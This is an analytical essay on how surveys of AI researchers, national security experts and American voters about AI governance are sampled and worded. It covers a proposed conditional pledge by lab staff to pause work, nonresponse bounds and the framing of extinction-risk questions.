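Signatures also don't show how strongly people feel. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch all appear on the July list, alongside colleagues who wanted to keep America's edge. By mid-September, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest, Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Steele had called on companies to slow down, and Kirsch had written that he was worried AI would "kill us all". They may have already held these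 views in July, or the summer's incidents may have changed their minds.

### The conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, outlines a work stoppage that would start only if enough people at every leading company agreed to join. The plan would have tested how much staff would give up for a slowdown.

The first step would be a survey asking staff whether they would sign any version of a pledge to pause their work, and if not, what would prevent them. Under the pledge, if at least N employees at each company signed, every signatory would stop advancing AI models for at least K months. The post does not specify N or K. Participants could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

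If the survey found enough interest, the organizers would build a secure website where staff could sign the pledge with their real names and prove where they worked. The names would stay confidential until the pledge took effect. Until then, the public would see the number of signatures at each company, but not the companies' names.

The pledge's big advantage over an open letter is that people could say they would gladly stop if everyone else did but see no point in stopping alone. It would also measure willingness to bear a cost. The pledge would still be a poor measure of support for an international agreement, because an engineer might want a treaty but be unable to go without pay for six months.

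The requirement that every company take part would be hard to meet. The post's tentative list includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, none of which is among the employers named in sources on the July statement. The post asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, and notes that these researchers might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs.

The author also expects the project to strengthen the case for government action whatever happens, because a large number of pledges would show how worried researchers are, and a small number would show that the industry can't regulate itself. That may be good campaigning, but a survey should be able to produce a result its organizers don't want. The author could not lead the project, and it is unclear whether anyone else has carried out the survey or the pledge.

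### Why staff are hard to survey

Researchers have no public list of AI company employees to sample from. They also need to check that respondents work at these companies, but the pledge's author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without some risk of exposure. AIWI's survey doesn't record IP addresses or require respondents to name their employer. This should encourage honest answers, but it makes it harder to confirm who respondents are or to compare companies.

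Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle to surveying staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill. Six of them stayed anonymous. Employees can answer a question about treaties without revealing secrets, but cautious ones may not want to work out what their agreements allow them to say.

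Some staff have reason to fear retaliation, even if their employer has never threatened it. A researcher on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. In July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names from the public list, although the request was mild and the two companies with the most signatories supported it. An anonymous survey would reduce this problem only if staff trusted that it was anonymous.

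Even in anonymous surveys, employees' financial interests could affect their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to go public, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Employees who own shares could lose a lot of money if an agreement delayed new models. Some might oppose an agreement for that reason, while others might support one that also held back their competitors.

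Employers' positions can influence answers in either direction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. By September 2026, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so employees who thought slowing down was foolish might have kept quiet.

A good survey would also have to ask separately about one company slowing down and all companies slowing down together. Coxon said that his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the risks but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). This is one man's impression, but people who think this way could oppose a pause at Anthropic and still support a treaty that applied to everyone. Asking only whether they favored "slowing down" would not capture both positions.

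## How sampling limits what the surveys show

AI company staff are hard to sample because researchers have no public list of them. Surveys of other experts have milder versions of the same problem. The table below compares ten of those surveys. Regions are where respondents worked or lived, and a dash marks missing information.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Analyzed | Response rate | Region | Fielded | Funder or sponsor |
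| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 3,030 | Up to 524 | 17% | 54% North America, 33% Europe, 12% Asia | Sept–Oct 2019 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy, Minerva Research Initiative |
| Rethink Priorities | People it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance | 229 | 107 | 47% | – | Oct–Nov 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
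| Schuett and colleagues | AGI safety and governance experts whom the team chose | 92 | 51 | 55% | – | Apr–May 2023 | – |
| Axios | Professors at 100 top US computer science programs | – | 213 | – | United States | July–Aug 2023 | Axios, Syracuse University |
| The Millennium Project | Its own network and website visitors | – | 229 | – | 39% Europe, 22% North America, 19% Latin America, 17% Asia, 3% Africa | Nov–Dec 2023 | – |
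| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% to 7.6% | 25% US, 11% UK, 8% China, the rest in 89 other countries | June–July 2024 | British public research funds, UCL |
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | – | 1,013 | – | United States | Aug–Oct 2024 | Pew Research Center |
| AAAI | Its own community | – | 475 | – | 53% North America, 20% Asia, 19% Europe | By March 2025 | AAAI |
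| CFR | Its members and partner institutes | – | Up to 362 | – | 84% North America | Apr–June 2026 | CFR |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Professional networks and referrals | 350 | 111 | 32% | United States | Apr–July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

Half of these surveys have no calculable response rate because the number of people invited is unknown. For the other five, the rate is a poor guide to quality because it doesn't account for experts who were never invited. Schuett and colleagues had the highest rate, which they call high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers, but they also had the shortest list and knew many of the people on it. The UCL team had the lowest rate, but it picked people at random from 165,226 authors.

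The surveys also differed in whether they paid respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) offered each respondent $150, which may have attracted some people with little interest in the subject. The London team offered nothing, so its respondents had to be interested enough to answer without pay.

### What counts as a response

The London survey's response rate is 7.6% counting everyone who started the questionnaire and 5.3% counting only those who finished it. But the team analyzed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people it invited, or 4.3%.

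The team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which apparently excluded a fifth of those who finished. The 4.3% response rate is the most useful one for interpreting the results, because the published percentages include only these respondents' answers. For the open question about researchers' greatest worry, the rate drops to 3.7%.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% and compare it with the 8% that Bao, Calice and Brossard got from AI scientists. The comparison is fair only if both teams counted people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

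The 17% response rate for the 2019 survey includes people who answered only part of it. The 434 people who rated the trustworthiness of actors were 14% of those invited. IST counted only people who finished, so the gap between its 32% response rate and the 17% would be wider if both teams had counted the same way.

### How much the missing answers could matter

One way to measure the possible effect of nonresponse is to calculate support twice, first assuming that everyone who didn't answer would have disagreed, then that they would all have agreed. Support among everyone invited must lie between the two results.

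In 2023, 50 of the 51 people who answered a survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that companies building AGI should commission third-party audits. The team had invited 92 people, so 41 opinions are missing. Support among all 92 would be 54% (50 people) if the other 41 all disagreed, and 99% (91 people) if they all agreed. This 45-point range equals the share of invited people who didn't answer.

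The table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Survey | Statement or policy | Support among respondents | Possible support among everyone invited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuett and colleagues | Third-party audits | 98% | 54–99% |
| Schuett and colleagues | Registering large training runs with a state actor | 78% | 43–88% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US pursuit of arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% | 19–88% |
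| O’Donovan and colleagues | Holding creators of AI systems responsible for their impacts | 67% | 3–99% |

More than half of the 92 invited experts supported audits, whatever the 41 who didn't respond think. The same is true of every practice that at least 47 respondents supported. The London survey has more than 80 times as many respondents, but most of the people invited didn't answer, so the level of support among everyone invited could fall almost anywhere.

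These limits are deliberately extreme, since it is hard to believe that none of the 95,256 missing authors would hold creators responsible. A more realistic test is how much the missing people would have to differ from respondents to change the conclusion. In the London survey, support among everyone invited would fall to half if 49% of the missing authors agreed, compared with 67% of respondents. In the IST survey, it would fall to half if 45% of the missing people favored arms control, compared with 61% of respondents. Differences of 16 to 18 percentage points are quite possible.

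The error from nonresponse equals the share of people missing multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' answers. If that difference were 2 points in the London survey, the error would be only 1.9 points, even though 96% of the authors are missing. If it were 20 points in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the error would be 9 points, even though most people answered. A low response rate makes the result depend heavily on this unmeasured difference, but it doesn't prove that the error is large.

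### What a margin of error covers

In the 2023 Axios poll, 22% of 213 professors chose a global organization or treaty as the best way to regulate AI. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For this result, the margin is 5.6 percentage points, which gives a range of about 16% to 28%.

The formula assumes that the pollster drew the professors at random and that those who answered are, in effect, still a random sample. If so, and if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would include the true share. The margin covers only the error from random sampling. It doesn't account for professors who deleted the email because regulation doesn't interest them. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin to 1.8 points, but the poll would still be missing those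 professors.

The margin of error for the 4,260 London respondents is at most 1.5 percentage points, but printing that figure next to their results would be seriously misleading because so little is known about the people who didn't reply.

Schuett and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around their average scores. These are a rough guide to which practices have clearly different scores. But because the team hand-picked the people it invited, the intervals don't show how far those scores are from the average of all AI experts.

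### Would weighting change the results?

Weighting a survey means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as workplace or country. Pollsters routinely weight surveys of the general public, but they can rarely weight surveys of AI experts, such as Pew's, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole field.

The best evidence on nonresponse in these surveys comes from the 446 nonrespondents whom Zhang and colleagues looked up online. In a regression, working in academia and having a lower h-index each predicted responding after accounting for the other characteristics, but region, gender and being a PhD student did not. Even so, the share working in industry was almost the same among respondents (35%) and nonrespondents (36%), since some people work in both sectors.

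Weighting for workplace would hardly change the published scores. For example, academics gave OpenAI an average trust score of 1.55, and industry researchers gave it 1.21. Academics made up 80% of respondents but 68% of nonrespondents. Reducing their weight to 68% would lower OpenAI's overall score by about 0.04 on a scale of 3.

Results from London are similar. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). Even if half the sample had worked at companies, the overall figure would have been about 5.5% instead of 5.1%.

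These calculations show only that a few known differences don't matter much. They can't correct for interest in AI governance, which public profiles don't record. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that interest had some effect on who answered their survey. Researchers could learn more by phoning a random sample of nonrespondents and asking them two or three of the questions, or by comparing people who answered at once with those who answered only after reminders.

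Outsiders can't easily run such tests. Zhang and colleagues publish detailed breakdowns but withhold individual answers, because respondents in such a small field might recognize one another. Schuett and colleagues released their data without the demographics.

### People who were never invited

Weighting can't do much for groups with almost no respondents. In the CFR survey, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1% of the 232 people who gave a location, or at most two people per region. Together, these regions contain most of the world's countries. If CFR weighted two Latin American respondents to represent their whole region, the regional result would mostly reflect those two people's opinions.

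The London survey reached 714 researchers in low- and middle-income countries. About 60% of them were in China or India, which leaves fewer than 300 people spread across 45 countries.

A sample's geographic makeup can look very different depending on whether respondents are grouped by where they work or where they studied. In the 2019 survey, only 12% of respondents worked in Asia, but 39% had taken their first degree there. The survey therefore includes many people who grew up in Asia, but few who would be affected if an Asian government signed a treaty.

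Geography affects answers to some questions more than others. The London team compared researchers in Britain with the rest of its sample and found no substantial differences on any major issue. But in 2019, researchers with first degrees from China considered US-China competition much more important than those with European degrees did.

There is also no neutral way to average the views of the world's experts. Giving each researcher equal weight would give most of the influence to countries with large AI industries. If each country had equal weight instead, as in the UN General Assembly, the result would depend largely on countries where these surveys had few or no respondents.

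Language also limited the sample, because the London questionnaire went only to people who had published in English. This excluded engineers in Shenzhen who publish only in Chinese, for example, and officials in Beijing who publish nothing. The questionnaire itself was only in English, but that probably lost few further responses, since everyone invited had already published in English.

Sampling from published papers also misses company staff who build products and write no papers. The London team tried to reduce this problem by using a website, popular with people at companies, where researchers post papers before formal publication, but more than three-quarters of its respondents still worked at universities or research organizations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company researchers to become harder to reach as AI research moves into firms with reasons for secrecy.

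An unbalanced sample sometimes accurately reflects an unbalanced field. In the 2019 survey, 91% of respondents were men, compared with 89% of nonrespondents. Men tended to rate every governance issue as less important than other respondents did. Machine learning researchers' answers might therefore change if more women joined the field, but sampling the existing field better would not change the results.

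### Networks and sponsors

Schuett and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at least one of their respondents, Robert Trager, listed the same affiliation. Another respondent, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, had co-written the 2019 survey with two members of Schuett's team. Two other respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the 2019 survey and commissioned the one by Rethink Priorities. Such connections are normal in a small field, but they make agreement between these surveys weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

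Referrals cause a related problem. IST asked participants to suggest others, and people tend to recommend colleagues whose views resemble their own. If the 111 respondents came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between members' answers, they would provide about as much information as 69 people chosen independently. The group size and correlation are invented, but a sample provides less information than its size suggests whenever people recommend others who think like them.

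Sponsors can influence who answers a survey as well as its questions. People who sympathize with an organization are more likely to open its email. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents are probably unusually interested in the kinds of risks IST works on. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, also campaigns on some of those risks, so any bias from the funder would probably skew the results in the same direction as any bias from IST's network.

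Survey results don't always reflect the sponsor's interests. The Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department program, helped fund the 2019 survey, but the researchers surveyed gave militaries some of the lowest trust scores.

Publicly funded researchers can also have positions of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers partly because an organization focused on existential risk ran it. Their paper ends by urging policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Neither view invalidates the data, but either could affect which questions a team asks and which results it puts in the abstract.

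### The case for small chosen samples

Schuett and colleagues argue that having only 51 respondents is less of a problem than it seems, because the field is small and the 92 people they invited included many of its leading experts. If so, their survey is closer to an incomplete census than to a small sample of a large population. But the argument depends on their own judgment of who counted as a leading expert, and they admit that they probably missed some.

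The case for choosing respondents rather than sampling at random is stronger for officials. A random sample of federal employees would include very few who have ever worked on AI or arms control, and most of the others would be guessing. IST says it wanted people with relevant expertise and was not trying to estimate the views of a broader population. Mauro reports that IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, stressed at the launch webinar that nearly all respondents had engaged with AI policy. This makes the survey more useful for learning what informed practitioners think, but less so for learning what the national security establishment as a whole thinks.

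Choosing respondents also works well for collecting ideas and objections. The 50 extra safety practices that respondents suggested in 2023 are useful no matter how few people suggested each one. Similarly, an engineer's objection that an inspection scheme would leak trade secrets is just as strong if nobody else raises it.

A survey of a chosen sample can't establish what a whole profession thinks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) opened its press release by claiming that "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their tolerance. That majority was 34 of the 350 people IST invited. The true share among the 350 could be anywhere from 10% to 94%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer both questions.

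## How question wording changes the answers

Question wording would affect the results even if every invited expert answered. Suppose a pollster asks ten experts whether an international treaty on AI is desirable, and eight say yes. She then asks the same ten to name the single best way to regulate AI, and two choose a treaty, six a national agency and two self-regulation by companies. A newspaper could report that 80% of experts want a treaty or that only 20% do, depending on which question it used.

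The respondents hold the same views under both wordings. The six who chose a national agency also want a treaty, but they think an agency matters more because it could start work next year. The two who chose the companies don't want a treaty and would prefer an agency to one. The pollster could get both figures again by offering two options at a time. A treaty would beat company self-regulation by eight votes to two and lose to a national agency by eight votes to two.

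The difference in question format could help explain why machine learning researchers trusted the UN more than the US government in 2019, while far more professors chose a US regulator than a global one in 2023. The researchers scored each institution separately, but each professor could choose only one option. The surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that any one person held both views, but the two are compatible.

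### Agreeing with a statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which is called acquiescence bias. According to Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, this is more common among less educated and less informed respondents. AI researchers are well educated, but some may know very little about treaty verification, so their answers to questions about it may still show this bias.

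A pollster can check for a bias toward agreeing by giving half the respondents the opposite statement. If 80% of one half agreed that a treaty is desirable and 35% of the other half agreed that it is undesirable, roughly 15% of people would apparently agree with both. Pew Research Center recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements rather than agree or disagree with a single one, and found in one experiment that this produced a very different result.

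Experts also have good reason to agree with abstract statements, because they can fill in the details themselves. In a June 2026 survey of likely American voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But only 21% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The ban would cover more systems than the first statement does, so the question format doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, many people who agreed with the statement evidently didn't want that kind of ban.

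### Leaving out the cost

In January 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support was 43%. People already knew that wars kill soldiers, but mentioning casualties in the question lowered support by 25 points.

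Questions about international agreements can mention a drawback in the same way. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents rated the statement that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". People who want cooperation only when it has no drawbacks have reason to disagree with this statement, but they could have agreed with a version that didn't mention sovereignty.

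A question can be unfair, though, if it mentions the drawbacks of only one option. The second Iraq question mentioned American casualties but not what might happen if Saddam Hussein stayed in power. A question about foreign inspectors that mentions stolen trade secrets should also mention what a country gives up by refusing inspections, such as any way to check what its rivals are building.

### The options on the list

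After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. Of the people who answered in their own words, 43% named something that wasn't on the list, compared with only 8% of those who were given the list. So if a survey on AI governance leaves a possible regulator off its list, few respondents will choose it, even if they can write it in.

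Answers also depend on how broadly an option is described. In January 2002, 52% of Americans said it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy. The war on terrorism was part of foreign policy, so the broader option should have been at least as popular. People probably thought of something less urgent when they read "foreign policy".

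The option in the professors' survey, "a global organization or treaty", is about as broad as "foreign policy". More professors might have chosen a specific treaty, such as "an agreement with China to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions".

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. In 2003, 45% of Americans favored legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples if they had just answered a question about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% if they hadn't. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might seem more moderate to experts who have just answered a question about halting all AI development. Pollsters can't remove this effect, but they can randomize the question order for each respondent so that it doesn't always favor the same proposal.

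### Undefined terms

People can answer a question differently when the same thing is described in different words. Pew Research Center found in 2005 that 51% of Americans favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favored letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Those respondents knew what both questions were about, whereas people asked about a term like AGI may have different things in mind.

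O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined because researchers disagree about its meaning. This avoided forcing a definition on people who reject it, but the 51% who called AGI inevitable may include some who meant a competent office assistant and others who meant a machine more intelligent than all of humanity, and only the latter have an obvious reason to want a treaty.

Changing a definition between surveys can make their results hard to compare. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of "high-level machine intelligence" from earlier surveys. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that, as a result, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 results.

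The term "international organization" is almost as vague as "AGI", though it sounds more familiar. One respondent may picture the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto, while another pictures engineers agreeing on technical standards.

### Asking for a probability of extinction

The sharpest dispute about wording in this field concerns forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the research organization AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

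O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this framing undermines the findings. In their view, it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended its methods in *FAQ* in 2025, before the paper came out. She explains that respondents were randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. One was about any cause involving AI advances, another was about humans failing to control AI, and the third was limited to the next 100 years. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" had a median of 5%.

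Grace also responds to the suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that a few very worried respondents did not produce the result.

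All four questions asked for the probability of a catastrophe, so the similar answers show only that small wording changes within that frame made little difference. They don't resolve the objection about the frame itself. A researcher who thinks such probabilities are meaningless could enter a number or skip the question, but neither would show why she objects.

Probabilities can show disagreement clearly if researchers publish all the answers, so O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they say the format reveals very little about diversity. Grace and colleagues published the distribution for at least one extinction question, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%. The habit of quoting only the median hides this. The survey also left some room for other concerns, since half of the respondents were asked about risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up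 as an example.

Grace calls the researchers' forecasts rough estimates and gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the answers show that some people working in AI worry about extinction, though people often assumed nobody in the field did. Second, governments have to act on somebody's guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. Both reasons seem right, but the first holds even if the 5% estimate is inaccurate, because it requires only that many researchers take the risk seriously.

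There is some evidence that question wording may affect estimates of extinction risk. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the usual question. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

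Grace replies that she knows of only one such result and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. The lightning example may well have pulled answers down, just as a percentage box may pull them up. She also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. Still, an effect this large is worth testing on AI researchers, with half answering in each format. Until someone does that, the 5% is better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than of how large they think it is.

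Grace also concedes that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. She sees some evidence that extinction may be a small part of it. Headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

### One greatest worry

The London team instead asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry. This let respondents raise concerns that pollsters hadn't thought of, including privacy, hype and the loss of skills, but it doesn't show which other dangers they take seriously.

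In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A question about top issues alone would have missed most of the people who expected extinction. The respondents were members of the public choosing among all political issues, so the gap could be much smaller among AI researchers.

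The 3% of researchers who named existential risk and the median estimate of 5% are therefore compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction but considers a flood of misinformation certain could easily name misinformation. The London question is also worded as if the respondent is worried, and it calls for a single answer. Some of the diversity the team found comes from asking thousands of people for one thing each and sorting their answers into so many categories.

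A better survey would use both methods. It could begin with the open question, because people who have just read a list are more likely to mention the ideas in it. Respondents could then rate how serious each of ten dangers is, and finally estimate the probability of one or two of them.

### Two surveys of the American public

Two surveys of ordinary Americans have features that expert surveys could borrow. Their percentages are not evidence of what experts think.

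*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through an online panel run by the research organization RAND. Respondents first rated how important it was for someone to monitor the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated this 6 or more out of 10. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

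Asking separately whether oversight is needed and who should provide it was a good idea, because people agree more easily on the need. "None of the above" was the most common answer to the second question. Without that option, the respondents who chose it would have had to pick an institution they didn't favor, and support for international oversight might have looked stronger than it was.

Among people who chose a form of governance, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues group the two as collaborative governance, but a public-private partnership could be entirely domestic, such as one between the Pentagon and OpenAI.

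Respondents' choices also varied with their concerns. With other factors held constant, each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. An expert survey could use the same method to learn whether support for a treaty comes from fear of AI or from general enthusiasm for international cooperation.

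The phrase "manage and operate" covers two different jobs, since a regulator manages the use of AI without operating it. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every institution listed. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters is more useful for showing how much the alternative matters. Respondents chose between pairs of policies:

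| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety measures or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for almost exactly the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when voters could choose safety measures instead. Most voters apparently preferred safety measures to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, so the difference doesn't mean that they were confused, as with the ten experts. Campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully report the figure that suited them.

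AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also presents eight framings of federal oversight, which drew between 59% and 78% support. These test the effect of wording less well because they describe different policies, including mandatory review and voluntary cooperation on testing. The report mentions split samples, in which different people answer different versions. But the published results don't give separate group sizes for these questions, although they do for others that only some respondents answered.

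The survey's one question on international governance included arguments from both sides. Supporters say that AI risks cross borders, while opponents say that agreements could constrain American companies as China continues without restrictions. After reading both, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Support was fairly similar among Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Many Republicans may support shared standards as long as they don't have to give up independence.

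### A question about an inspectorate

A better question about the International AI Inspectorate would tell respondents what they are choosing. For example (all the details are invented):

> Suppose the United States, China and 20 other countries plan to found an International AI Inspectorate. Its staff could enter any data center in a member country that holds more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, with two days' notice, to check that nobody is training a model above an agreed size. They could not copy models or fine companies, but would report violations to all member governments.
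>
> Inspections would delay the largest new models by about three months, and inspectors might learn some trade secrets. Without the inspectorate, each country would inspect only its own data centers and could not check what other countries were building.
>
> What would you prefer your government to do?
>
> - Join the inspectorate
> - Stay out and inspect its own data centers
> - Stay out and have no inspections
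> - Something else (please describe)
> - Don't know

**Powers.** The question specifies where inspectors can go, what they look for and what happens if they find it, so respondents can support visits without endorsing international fines. The limit on copying models addresses an obvious objection, but respondents who doubt that the limit would hold can still withhold support.

A three-month delay gives respondents a definite cost to weigh. The question also names a cost of staying out, so it avoids the problem with the Iraq question. The pollster should base both costs on the best available estimates and ask a supporter and an opponent of inspections to check the wording before the survey begins.

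Many Americans would probably answer a question about an international AI agreement differently if they were told China would not join. The AI Policy Institute's question didn't say whether China would join, so some respondents may have pictured an agreement among allies and others a global one. A pollster could test this by telling half the sample that China would not join and comparing the two groups' answers.

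The main alternative here is national inspection, which attracts more respondents than no oversight would. The third option is for people who oppose both. Respondents who want a total halt can choose "something else", and those who are undecided can choose "don't know".

Questions about whether respondents trust the inspectors and expect the inspectorate to exist by 2035 should come after the question about support, so that pessimism about its chances doesn't influence the answer.

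Testing several versions of a question takes more respondents than most expert surveys have. If 800 respondents were split between two versions, a difference of more than about 7 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 111 respondents, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, the difference would have to be about 19 points. A small survey could instead ask everyone who would join whether they still would if the delay were a year, and everyone who would stay out what change would persuade them.
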